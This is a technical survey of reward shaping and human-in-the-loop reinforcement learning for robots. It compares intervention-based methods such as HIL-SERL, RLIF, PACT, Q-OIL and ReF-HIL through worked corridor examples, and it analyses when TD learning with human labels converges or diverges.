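*A Unified Framework* sorts methods by what they do to the task's reward and by how strong a guarantee their designers have proved. Only methods that add to the reward count as shaping. TAMER and Deep TAMER replace the reward, while COACH, Advise and PIES leave it unchanged and act on the policy or the choice of action. The top grade of guarantee is exact preservation of the best policy, and the next, which PIES gets, is recovery of the best policy in the limit. The survey moves Harutyunyan and colleagues' method from the top grade to the bottom one, which is for methods with only empirical support.

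None of the additive methods counted in the survey takes live feedback from a person. This slightly overstates the gap. The Mario method used live advisers, but the survey classifies it as advice, and the count omits FRESH, which adds bonuses predicted from human marks. Neither method has a valid guarantee, however. The survey's counts also cover only the methods it reviews.

Recent proofs come mostly from work on curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and can distract it just as praise can. Generalized reward matching, a 2024 method, gives the agent each bonus and then cancels it with a penalty before the episode ends. For example, at γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 exactly cancels a bonus of 1 given two steps earlier. Another method, ADOPS (2025), changes a bonus only when, by the critic's estimates, it would alter how actions rank by task reward. ADOPS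 kept the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, a long and difficult Atari game, where earlier corrections did not. Either method could apply to praise, but ADOPS would depend on the critic's estimates of the task's values, which are poorest early in training, when the agent most needs help.

Some researchers learn the potential instead of the reward, so that the shaping preserves the optimal policy wherever the potential comes from. Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked people to name intermediate states on the way to the goal, which is easier than rating every state, and built a potential from their answers. In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences between recordings. The survey reports their guarantee as claimed but unverified, because their program periodically recomputes stored rewards from the newest potential.

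### A safe potential can still be a slow one

The theorem covers only which policy is best in the end, not how long the agent takes to learn it. Wiewiora used the link between shaping and starting values to work out the effect on learning time. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, values that start too low can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, values that start too high keep it polynomial, because the agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries and moves on to untried ones. A cautious person who rates everything low therefore won't change which policy is best, but may make learning very slow. In heuristic-guided learning, by contrast, low guesses were safer.

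Even with perfect ratings, the agent's starting Q-values affect how quickly it learns. If the potentials equal the true values (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the corridor), every correct move earns exactly zero in total and every wrong one earns between −0.07 and −0.19, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. But if its Q-values start at zero, a correct move it has tried looks no better than a wrong one it hasn't, so it has to try each wrong move to rule it out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this on a 25 × 25 grid and finds that slightly pessimistic starting values work better. If Q-values start at −0.05, the first correct move the agent tries rises in value above the rest. According to the survey, the same researchers found that adding a constant to the potential, which in theory doesn't change the best policy,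 also improved learning with neural networks.

Laud and DeJong showed in 2003 that shaping helps when it shortens the wait between an action and an informative reward. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues proved that certain shaping rewards reduce the amount of experience one kind of exploring agent needs. Both results depend on the quality of the shaping signal, so there is no general guarantee that a potential function built from human feedback will speed up learning when most of its values are missing.

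### Should feedback be able to change the goal?

If feedback is guaranteed never to change the best policy, the person giving it can't change that policy on purpose. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching S5, but someone is asleep there and the person giving feedback wants the agent to stay in S1. A low potential for S4 may delay the agent, but no set of potentials will keep it away once it has learned the values. Ordinary extra reward would keep it away. Staying in S1 forever is better than walking to S5 if it earns more than 0.073 per step, so a reward of +1 on every thirteenth step is enough.

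The best argument for the guarantee is also that so little feedback can redirect the agent, because trainers can then redirect it by accident when they praise generously, respond late or miss things. In the Mario paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that advice is heuristic and should only guide the agent towards its existing task. Optimising the advice itself would make sense if it came from a perfect oracle, but otherwise it will probably produce worse behaviour and may prevent the agent from solving the task at all. Hu and colleagues (2020), whose work the survey describes, are also wary of turning human knowledge into numbers. Their agent learns how much weight to give the human's shaping reward by checking how it affects the task's reward, and it can learn to ignore harmful advice.

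All of this assumes that the task's reward is correct. If the reward is only a proxy for the intended goal, a method that preserves the reward's optimal policy also preserves its errors, and testing advice against the reward rejects the advice that would correct them. PIES has the same weakness because it drops the person's objections on a schedule. A guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same would rule out corrections like those in ICoPro, which taught the Seaquest agent to rescue divers even though the game's score undervalues rescues.

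The case for letting feedback change the goal is strongest for vetoes. When a person vetoes an action because it would wake someone, that single judgement supplies information missing from the reward. The case is weaker for praise, because people praise progress as well as results. A +1 for stepping right may mean "this is the way to S5" or "I like it when you move right", and only the first is safe to turn into a potential. The button sends the same signal for both, so the designer has to decide beforehand how the agent should interpret it, for instance by providing separate controls for hints, which the agent treats as a potential, and objections, which it treats as part of the task.

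## When spreading a judgement misleads the agent

Bootstrapping raises the value of actions that lead to good states, but the action that leads to a human takeover is usually a mistake. Suppose reaching the exit, S5, gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent mistakenly moves left from S3 to S2. The person takes over for one move to return the agent to S3, and the agent then reaches S5 on its own. Once TD learning has converged, moving right from S2 is worth 0.81, so the TD target for the mistake is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which credits it with most of the reward for reaching S5.

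In a table this small, the credit does no harm. An agent that goes straight to the exit after its mistake really can expect 0.729, and moving right from S3 still has the higher value, 0.9. The credit can mislead an agent that has no good estimate for the better move. Suppose a side passage leads from S2 to S5 in two steps, and the person rescues the agent through it. The mistake then has a value of 0.81, while moving right from S3, which nobody has tried, still has its starting value of 0, so the agent learns to turn back. This is probably common on real robots, because a rescue rarely passes through the exact position where the robot went wrong.

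The credit is also wrong if the agent can't repeat the rescue on its own. If it would have stayed at the left-hand end without help, turning back earns it nothing when it is alone, and 0.729 is the value of turning back only when a person is nearby.

Rewarding the takeover makes the problem worse. Suppose the program adds a bonus of 0.5 to the person's move from S2 so that the agent learns to copy it. That move is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31. A single critic passes the bonus back, which raises the value of the mistake of turning back by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, from 0.729 to 1.179. This is higher than the value of moving right, which is 0.9. Since the agent can collect the bonus on every round trip, further updates raise the value of turning back to 2.37, and the agent circles between S2 and S3.

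### HIL-SERL and its advice to the operator

Most of the recent work on this problem extends one robot-training system, HIL-SERL, or uses it as the baseline. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as follows:

1. The operator collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on them pays the robot 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.
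2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. The program stores the operator's steps in both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary replay buffer, and the robot's own steps only in the latter. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer.

The critic's TD target is

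y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy

This target uses the value of the action the agent would take next, not the best one known. In the rescued episode, suppose the agent would still move left from S2 nine times in ten, and the critic gives that move a value of 0. The target for the original mistake is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.073. It rises towards 0.729 as the agent learns to copy the rescue. With a neural network, it can rise sooner because the critic may give the agent's action in S2 nearly the same value as the person's.

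The robot succeeded in every test of every task, including inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but threading a timing belt took six. Policies that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of tests on average. The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot learned to flip an object in a pan, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of tests and never fitted the dashboard.

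However, Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success. Such interventions make the critic overestimate values, especially early on, and can destabilise training. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. The methods below build a remedy into the learning algorithm instead of leaving it to the operator.

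### Counting a takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) needs no task reward. It gives the agent −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step, including the steps the person takes. In the rescued episode, moving left from S3 gets −1 and moving right stays at 0. The mistake ranks below the correct move however well the rescue went, and even if nobody has tried the correct move.

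A penalty also spreads less than a bonus. When the TD target uses the best next action, a penalty on one move in S3 doesn't affect S2 or S4 as long as S3 has a better move. A penalty passes back only from states with no good move, which the agent should avoid, while a large enough bonus passes back from any state. If the target uses the policy's own next action, the penalty reaches earlier states, but its effect there shrinks as the agent stops making the mistake.

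RLIF doesn't require a skilled operator. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows the car a poor action, but the decision to step in is still informative. In a simulated walking task, the expert who intervened scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is a good policy. RLIF scored 103 after learning from these interventions, while HG-DAgger, which imitates the expert's corrections, scored 12. With a human operator and a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a tightly fitting peg in 20 minutes, with 100% success, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

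The method depends on when the person intervenes. The simulated experts usually intervened when their own action was better than the agent's by more than a margin δ, according to a reference policy's value estimates. When they intervened at random times instead, the average score fell from 78 to 35 in a pen-turning task and from 104 to 67 in walking. In a hopping task it fell only from 109 to 91, perhaps because the experts' actions were themselves useful training data.

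Luo and colleagues prove that the agent's return falls short of the best possible by at most

min( V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp ) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the best possible return, V_ref is the return of the policy the person uses to judge the agent, and V_exp is the return the person achieves when in control. ε measures how often the agent's choices differ from the person's. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two gaps, the person needs to be good at either judging or acting, not necessarily both.

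People often respond late, though. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks moved by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% moved by more than 3.3 seconds.

A late takeover puts the penalty on the wrong step. Suppose the agent turns back in S3, turns back again in S2, and the person takes over in S1. The −1 falls on the move from S2. Turning back in S3 has a target of 0.9 × 0 = 0, because the agent could still have gone right from S2. Left and right from S3 therefore have the same value, so RLIF does not learn that turning back there was a mistake.

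GAINS keeps the penalty and adds a reward of 10 for success. Its critic predicts a distribution of returns for each action instead of an average, and drops the highest predictions when it computes targets. The robot then samples several actions and takes the one whose worst predicted returns are highest. For example, it prefers an action that always returns 6 to one that returns 10 or 2 with equal chance. Its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's. GAINS makes the robot more cautious, but it doesn't estimate the delay, so it can't move a penalty back to the step that caused it.

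### Finding the part that went wrong

PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tries to locate the mistake inside a successful episode. It first trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete from the camera images and the arm's position. The training assumes that step t of a demonstration with T steps is t/T of the way through. When a person has taken over and rescued an episode, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It treats the stretch from that point as faulty until progress rises for three steps in a row, or until the takeover.

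The size of the correction comes from the takeover state s_h, where a_n is the agent's action and a_h is the person's:

A = max( Q̄(s_h, a_n) − Q̄(s_h, a_h), 0 )

Every step in the faulty stretch then gets the target

y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − ωA

The weight ω rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end, because later steps are more likely to have caused the takeover. Suppose that in S2 the critic gives the agent's choice (left) a value of 0.6 and the person's choice (right) a value of 0.5. Then A is 0.1, and the target for the mistake in S3 falls from 0.54 to 0.44.

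The correction disappears once the critic ranks the person's action above the agent's. With the correct values for S2, 0.81 for right and 0.656 for left, A is zero and the mistake keeps its value of 0.729. PACT therefore corrects the critic's disagreement with the person at the takeover, which differs from the credit the mistake received from the rescue.

PACT still raised average success over five tasks on a real robot arm to 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10% to 62.5%. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's action and away from its own rejected one. After 30 minutes of an insertion task, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the direct policy training, so the correction seems to matter more.

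Liu and colleagues also checked whether the critic overestimates the value of mistakes. On the faulty stretches, HIL-SERL's values exceeded the return recorded in the episode by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below it. The recorded return includes the success that the person brought about, so the right value for an unaided robot is probably lower. PACT's values are lower, but nobody knows how much lower they should be. In four of the five tasks, PACT's values were further from the recorded return than HIL-SERL's.

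The method inherits the progress model's errors. A robot turning a screw makes much the same movement at 20% and 80% of the task, and some tasks require a step back before the next step forward. In either case, the program may subtract value from steps that were fine.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by using the record of whether the robot or a person was in control. Its method, HABC, fine-tunes vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Each episode ends with a single label, success or failure. If a person took over at any point, only the robot's steps after the last takeover get that label.

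The rule also prevents the opposite error. If the robot fails after the person has given back control, labelling the whole episode a failure also marks the person's good correction as bad. In the corridor, this would happen if the agent turned round in S4 after the rescue and ran out of time.

On three two-armed tasks with soft objects such as bags and pouches, HABC raised success from 36%, 44% and 12% to 60%, 78% and 22% with the same training budget as the comparison methods. Its best results after extra rounds of training were 92%, 88% and 38%. The tests didn't isolate the labelling rule, so its share of the gain is unknown. Under this rule, the outcome label never marks the steps before a takeover as bad, although the person's decision to intervene suggests that some of them were.

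### Learning from recorded returns

Wang and Wang (2026) make nearly the opposite criticism in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, arguing that TD targets based on the robot's own policy give human interventions too little credit. In the earlier calculation, for example, while the agent still mostly moves left from S2, only 0.073 of the success reaches the step before the takeover, and good steps earlier in the episode get even less.

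For each short sequence of actions, the critic learns to predict the return that the episode actually produced, without bootstrapping. To improve the policy, the program takes a stored state and compares the action sequence in the buffer with the one the policy would choose now. The policy then imitates whichever has the higher predicted return, so it copies people's actions while they score higher and reinforces its own once those do. The program doesn't need a record of which steps came from a person.

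With the new method, a real robot learned to pick up a USB plug and insert it with 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. In simulation, the new method reached 99% on two tasks after 0.32 and 0.38 hours, while HIL-SERL reached 100% after 3.19 and 3.85 hours. The simulated times slightly favour the new method because its training was timed only from the first saved version of the policy. Wang and Wang list an experiment that would compare recorded returns with bootstrapping but don't report its results, so the speed may come as much from the action sequences or the imitation rule as from the recorded returns.

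When a human rescues the agent from a mistake, recorded returns give the mistake full credit immediately. In the corridor, if the agent turns back in S3 and is rescued, the return is 0.729, whether or not the agent could have recovered alone. *ReF-HIL* points out that a later human recovery can therefore raise the value of earlier mistakes.

An attentive person makes this worse. Suppose the person always rescues the agent after it turns back, but doesn't react when it moves right and then stalls in S4 until time runs out. If it stalls half the time, moving right from S3 has an average return of 0.45. Turning back averages 0.729, so the policy imitates turning back. TD targets based on the agent's own next action have less of this problem because they reflect what the agent would do without the rescue. What Wang and Wang call dilution therefore partly protects the agent from this error.

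Learning from recorded returns can also undervalue a good correction because of a later failure. If the person moves the agent right from S2 and the agent then fails, the return for that move is zero. Bootstrapping would instead value the move at 0.9 times the estimated value of S3, which the agent may have learned from better episodes.

### Keeping a bonus where the person gave it

Q-OIL rewards takeovers but stops the reward from travelling. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, train two critics on the same stored steps. The task critic ignores the bonus:

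y_task = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds a bonus b to every step under human control, but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

y_opt = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

For the agent's own steps, b is zero. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt, and a small imitation term pulls it towards the person's actions.

In the rescued episode with b = 0.5, the optimistic critic gives the person's move from S2 a value of 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, as the single critic did at first. But the target for the mistake uses the task critic's value for S2, so it stays at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, below the 0.9 for moving right. The agent therefore has a strong reason to copy the person when it is in S2, but no extra reason to go there.

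The bonus also fades without a schedule, because the agent gets no bonus when it later makes the same move by itself, and the critic learns the average over all stored copies of the move. After one human move and nine of the agent's own, the average bonus is 0.05. This limits the damage from bad corrections. Suppose the person wrongly moves the agent left from S3. The optimistic value of that move is 0.729 + 0.5 = 1.229, so the agent copies it. After two repeats without the person, the average bonus is 0.167, the move is worth 0.896, and the agent goes back to moving right. The imitation term might delay this return slightly.

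With simulated interventions, Q-OIL's success rate hardly changed for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while success with a single critic fell as the bonus grew. Plots of the values on a 20 × 20 grid showed that a single critic spread the bonus to all the visited cells, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal.

They then fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 tests, and poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten tests. With the bonus set to zero, the success rates were 0% and 30%. The bonus seems useful if it stays in place, though the pouring task had only ten tests.

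Credit can still be misplaced in two ways. The task critic passes the ordinary reward back through a rescue, so the mistake keeps its value of 0.729. A neural network can also spread part of the bonus to steps that resemble the person's, even without bootstrapping. Teegavarapu and colleagues consider this spread helpful because it widens the region the robot explores, but they would like better control over where the bonus goes.

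### A floor under the person's actions

*ReF-HIL* adjusts values in two ways. It uses a one-sided penalty to keep the critic from valuing successful human behaviour too low, and it lowers the value of what the robot did before a takeover.

A separate learner trains on successful demonstrations and on takeovers that the person carried through to success. It produces a reference action for each state and an estimate I(s) of that action's value. The main critic then splits each Q-value into two parts:

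Q(s, a) = B(s) + D(s, a)

B(s) is its own value for the reference action, and D(s, a) is how much better or worse another action is. Training adds two losses:

floor: max( I(s) − B(s), 0 )²

ranking: max( c + D(s, a_pre), 0 )

Here a_pre is any of the last ten actions the robot took before a takeover, and c is a small margin. The ranking loss is zero only if each of these actions is worth at least c less than the reference action.

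In the earlier example, the rescue through the side passage left the mistake with a value of 0.81 and the untried correct move with a value of 0. If a demonstration went right from S3, the floor keeps the value of that move near 0.9 from early in training. With c = 0.05, the ranking loss keeps the mistake at 0.85 or below. The correct move then ranks above the mistake before the agent has reached the exit on its own.

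The person can also mark a state as unrecoverable, for example after the robot drops a part out of reach. Training sets that state's value to the penalty for failing for the rest of the episode, and TD learning propagates the low value back to the steps that led there.

In five real-robot tasks, including fitting a gear and routing two cables, the method succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of tests. HG-DAgger, the best comparison method, succeeded in 5% to 86.7%. Without the floor and the ranking, the method's success rate in cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7%.

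In a check five minutes into training on cable routing, a critic without the two losses greatly underestimated the early steps of a successful run, which is the opposite of the problem PACT found. Its values were off by 0.648 on average, compared with 0.136 for the full method. The two findings are compatible because PACT examined faulty stretches of rescued episodes, while this check used a run that the robot completed alone. The same critic can overvalue mistakes and also undervalue good steps that come long before success.

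At ten actions a second, the ten-action window covers one second, so it can rank nine harmless actions below the reference along with the mistaken one. It can also miss the mistake when the operator reacts as late as some did in the GAINS study.

The floor also has a weakness, because the reference is learned mainly from successes. Suppose a person demonstrates a risky shortcut that works once in ten attempts, and the demonstration happens to succeed. The reference value is 0.9, while the value estimated from the robot's experience is 0.09. If the floor and the TD loss have equal weight, the value settles halfway, at 0.495, and the robot prefers the shortcut to a safe route worth 0.4. Failures correct the reference only if the person marks them as beyond recovery.

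A slow demonstration does less harm when it is used as a floor, because it sets a low minimum value that the critic's estimate can exceed. But the method also has an "action fence", which keeps the value of any action too unlike the person's below that of the reference action. A better action that no person has demonstrated may therefore never rank first. In the gear task, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved episode length.

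### What each method needs from the person

The methods differ clearly in the side-passage rescue. The table covers the case where the agent has turned back in S3, the person has taken it from S2 to the exit through the passage, and there are no demonstrations. Moving right from S3 would be worth 0.9, but nobody has tried it. The values shown are tabular estimates after learning has settled.

| Method | What it relies on | Left from S3 (the mistake) | Right from S3 (untried) |
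|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD learning | Short, specific corrections | 0.81 | 0 |
| RLIF | Prompt takeovers | −1 | 0 |
| PACT | A first correction better than the robot's action | 0.81 | 0 |
| Max-Q imitation | Rescues that don't hide mistakes | 0.81 | 0 |
| Q-OIL | Corrections that point roughly the right way | 0.81 | 0 |
| ReF-HIL | Successes worth matching | Below the reference action | Depends on the reference |

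Only RLIF is certain to rank the correct move first. The other methods need a demonstration that covers S3, or an agent that explores enough to try moving right. In practice they all start from demonstrations, which may be why they work as well as they do.

The demands on the person's skill are harder to meet than they seem. In Q-OIL's study of eight people, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. ROVE treats interventions on humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad, because such robots are hard to control remotely. PACT, however, assumes that the person's first action is always better than the robot's. Methods are safer with ordinary operators if they use only the fact that the person took over, as RLIF does, or let the influence of a bad correction fade, as Q-OIL does.

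Nobody has tested PACT, Max-Q imitation, Q-OIL and ReF-HIL against each other, so these four newest methods can't be ranked. Results for their common baseline, HIL-SERL, also vary widely. It reached 100% in its own tests, averaged 58% in PACT's, and scored between 0% and 17% in ReF-HIL's. Differences in robots, tasks and training time probably explain much of this, since HIL-SERL also reached 100% in Wang and Wang's tests when it had five hours. The tests show that the new methods learn faster, but not that HIL-SERL would fail with more time.

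### Which judgements should spread

Other methods depend on spreading. Agents trained with proxy value propagation drove far worse without it, even though spreading also gives a high value to the step into a takeover, which is the error that Q-OIL's second critic prevents. Unlike Q-OIL, proxy value propagation has no task reward, so its labels must serve as the reward, and a label that did not spread would give the agent information about only one state.

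When there is a task reward, it can carry information about the goal from state to state, and the person's judgement of an action can stay where it was made. A correction says that one action was better than another in a particular state. It doesn't say that the state was a good place to be, and the need for a correction suggests the reverse. *OHP-RL* therefore keeps such comparisons out of the critic's targets and uses them to adjust the policy. A learned gate sets their strength in each state. Training pushes the gate towards zero in states where the robot acted alone, and towards

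1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a)))

in states where the person took over, with a drawn from the current policy. The influence of a correction thus shrinks as the robot's own action improves, though not to nothing. When the two actions are equally good, the gate's target is still 0.5.

Bootstrapping is, however, the right tool for judgements about states, such as "the task is done" and "this can't be recovered". These describe where the robot is, regardless of who brought it there, and the steps that led there deserve a share of the credit or blame. Objections to the state in which the operator took over are similar, but the penalty must spread back far enough. RLIF's penalty spreads back only to the first state with a good alternative, which works only if the operator takes over promptly.

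A correction can also spread forward without changing any value estimates. Cai and colleagues, for example, copy it to the states they predict the robot would reach next. This method gives no credit to the steps before the takeover. It suits errors that continue in the same direction, such as a car drifting out of its lane, because the same correction stays right for the next few moments. It works less well for a robot hand if the next movement needs the opposite correction.

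When a task reward and an operator are both available, a designer can therefore let the reward and any marks on states spread to other states, but apply bonuses and corrections only in the states where the operator gave them.

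## When learning from mixed targets is stable

When an agent fits some values to human labels and bootstraps the others from its own estimates, those estimates may never settle. Learning is stable if the estimates stop changing, apart from small fluctuations, and end up near values that lead to good choices. The second condition excludes cases where the agent has learned nothing, such as when all its estimates settle at zero.

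### A table always settles

Suppose the critic is a table and there are two rules for its entries. The program holds every labelled entry at the human's value h(s, a). It sets every other entry to

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The values settle because applying the rules once to every entry brings any two different tables closer together. If the largest gap between matching entries is d before the update, the new gap is at most γd. The labelled entries are equal after the update. For unlabelled entries, subtracting one table's value from the other's cancels the rewards and leaves γ times the gap between two maxima. Those maxima differ by at most d because each entry in one list is within d of its partner in the other. Averaging over random next states can't widen the gap.

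An update that shrinks the distance between any two tables in this way is a contraction. Only one table can satisfy both rules, because the update would leave two solutions unchanged and so could not bring them closer together. Every starting table converges to that solution, because each round changes the entries by at most γ times as much as the round before. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds remove 99% of the initial error. An agent that learns from single steps in the corridor also converges to this solution, provided it keeps trying every unlabelled move. In a random environment, its learning rate must also shrink over time.

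The same reasoning shows that bad labels can do only limited damage. If two people's labels never differ by more than e, the tables learned from them also differ by at most e. If there is no task reward and all labels lie between −1 and 1, no value can end up outside that range.

The proof also shows that, without a task reward, every state from which the agent can't reach a label ends up with the value zero, and more training doesn't change this. Let M be the largest absolute value among these states. Each move from them leads to another such state or ends the episode, so M is at most γM, which is only possible if M is zero. Suppose the person has labelled only the moves in S2, and a one-way door stops the agent from going back from S3. All four values in S3 and S4 then converge to zero, whatever their initial values, and the agent has no reason to prefer either direction.

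Without the door, the single label in S2 made the agent circle between S2 and S3. The values it learned were also stable. The contraction proof guarantees that the values converge, but whether they produce useful behavior depends on where the labels are.

### The deadly triad

A network breaks the proof because fitting one value changes others. Trouble becomes possible when three things come together:

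- **Function approximation:** the critic generalises between states instead of storing each value separately.
- **Bootstrapping:** the targets include the critic's own estimates.
- **Off-policy data:** the updates cover states in different proportions from those the agent's current policy would produce.

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad because it can make value estimates diverge. When the agent is evaluating a fixed policy with a linear critic, whose values are weighted sums of fixed features, giving up any one of the three avoids the problem. With neural networks, even on-policy data doesn't guarantee that the estimates stay stable.

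Interactive learning is almost inherently off-policy. A takeover brings the agent to states it would not have reached alone, the replay buffer holds steps from old policies, and many methods sample human steps more often than they occurred.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published the simplest example in 1997. A critic has a single weight w and gives one state the value w and the state that always follows it the value 2w. There is no reward, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose the agent updates only the first state. Its TD target is γ × 2w, which at γ = 0.9 is 1.8w. The agent raises w toward the target, but this raises the second state's value twice as much, so the target moves further away.

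A target network does not cure this. If the agent fully refits the critic between copies, each copy multiplies the weight by 2γ:

new w = 2γ × old w = 1.8 × old w

Starting from 0.1, the weight passes 35 after ten copies. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, point out that the copying period only slows the divergence. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred updates multiply the weight by about 2,200 without a target network, but by 1.8 if they fall between two copies. With soft updates, the weight still grows by about 0.4% per update for τ = 0.005.

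Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, explain the example by comparing two forces. The first is the target's sensitivity to the old weight, which is 2γ, and the second is the fitted value's sensitivity to the new weight, which is 1. Learning converges when the second is larger, which here requires γ below 0.5. Updating the second state as well helps, because its value is twice as sensitive to the weight as the first state's. If the second state leads back to itself, learning at γ = 0.9 converges as long as the first state receives less than a third of the updates. An agent following its own policy would easily meet that condition, since it would spend nearly all its time in the second state.

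Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often value estimates diverge in practice by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded 100. Plain Q-learning without a target network soft-diverged in 61% of runs, and the versions that bootstrapped from a target network did so least often. Estimates frequently passed a million, but they never grew without limit, and most later fell back below 100.

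Longer multi-step targets made soft divergence rarer. Larger networks made it more common, which the researchers had not expected. Sampling some steps much more often than others also made it more common, so methods that oversample human steps could have the same problem. However, the Atari agents in these experiments had no human teacher and oversampled steps with large TD errors.

With labels between −1 and 1 and no task reward, a critic output above 1 indicates an error. An output of 3, for example, comes from approximation or unfinished learning, because the labels can't produce a value that high.

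### Adding a human label to the two-state example

Now suppose the person gives the second state the value h, and training adds this label to the loss with weight b:

(w − 2γ × old w)² + b(2w − h)²

Setting the slope to zero gives

new w = (2γ × old w + 2bh) / (1 + 4b)

The old weight's coefficient in each update is now 2γ / (1 + 4b). Learning converges when this coefficient is below 1, which requires b > 0.2 at γ = 0.9. The second state's value then converges to h × b / (b − 0.2).

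| Label weight b | Factor on the old weight | Second state settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | no settled value |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | no settled value |
| 0.21 | 0.98 | 21h |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 3h |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.25h |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.02h |

Because the TD target keeps pushing the shared weight up, a label weighted just enough to stop the growth leaves the second state's value at 21 times the label. Even when the label and the TD target are weighted equally, that value ends up 25% above the label.

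Sparse feedback makes b, the effective weight of the labels, small. If 40 of 5,000 steps are labelled and the agent samples all stored steps equally, b is about 0.008. Sampling one labelled step for every five unlabelled ones would raise it to 0.2, and filling half of each batch with labelled steps would raise it to 1.

This example does not prove a general result. It works because the label and the TD target both act on the same single parameter. A label on the first state would have to be weighted above 0.8, and a label on a state that shares no features with the others would not stop the growth. With several parameters, a little extra pull on them can even make a stable critic unstable, as work on regularization has shown.

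### What theory says about target networks

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for several linear algorithms that can otherwise diverge, including Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy. But it supplements the usual soft update with projections, which pull the weights back if they leave a large ball around zero, and ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights. The target network must also change much more slowly than the critic. Learning then converges to a regularized solution, which differs from the ideal one.

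In the two-state example, adding the penalty ηw² to the loss makes the weight w converge instead of growing when η exceeds 0.8, but it also pulls labelled values towards zero. With a label weight of 0.1 and η = 2, the second state's value settles at a quarter of the person's rating.

Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, argue that such penalties are less safe than they look. They built a three-state task in which, for some off-policy data, no amount of regularization does better than guessing zero for every state. In another version, a penalty of about 0.063 makes the error arbitrarily large, even though the critic works without a penalty. The error bound from the 2021 proof is correct, but when they applied it to their first case, it allowed errors about 2,000 times as large as those from guessing zero, which gives a designer almost no assurance.

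They also found that a penalty suited to one mix of training data can be useless for another. This matters with a human teacher because the mix changes as the agent improves and the person intervenes less.

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) keeps the ordinary copying rule and shows that whether it is enough for stability depends on the learning rate. If the rate shrinks towards zero, periodic copying doesn't make a divergent method converge. If the rate stays fixed, as it usually does in practice, a long enough copying period brings the weights close to a solution, provided that full refitting between copies would be stable.

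In a test on Baird's counterexample, a well-known task with seven states and no rewards in which off-policy TD learning diverges, copying every 1, 5 or 10 steps failed with a learning rate of 0.01, while copying every 500 steps or more converged. The critic in this task can represent any set of seven values exactly, so full refitting works like updating a table and shrinks errors. In the two-state example, full refitting multiplies the weight by 1.8, so no copying period helps.

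Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, turns this condition into an exact result for linear Q-learning. The best next action can change whenever the weights change, so Lee measures the worst growth rate over every possible order of such changes. If that rate is below 1 for the fully refitted update, learning converges to the exact solution with any sufficiently long copying period or any sufficiently small soft step. The proof needs no projections or penalties, but it doesn't establish how long the period must be for a given task, and intermediate periods must be checked separately.

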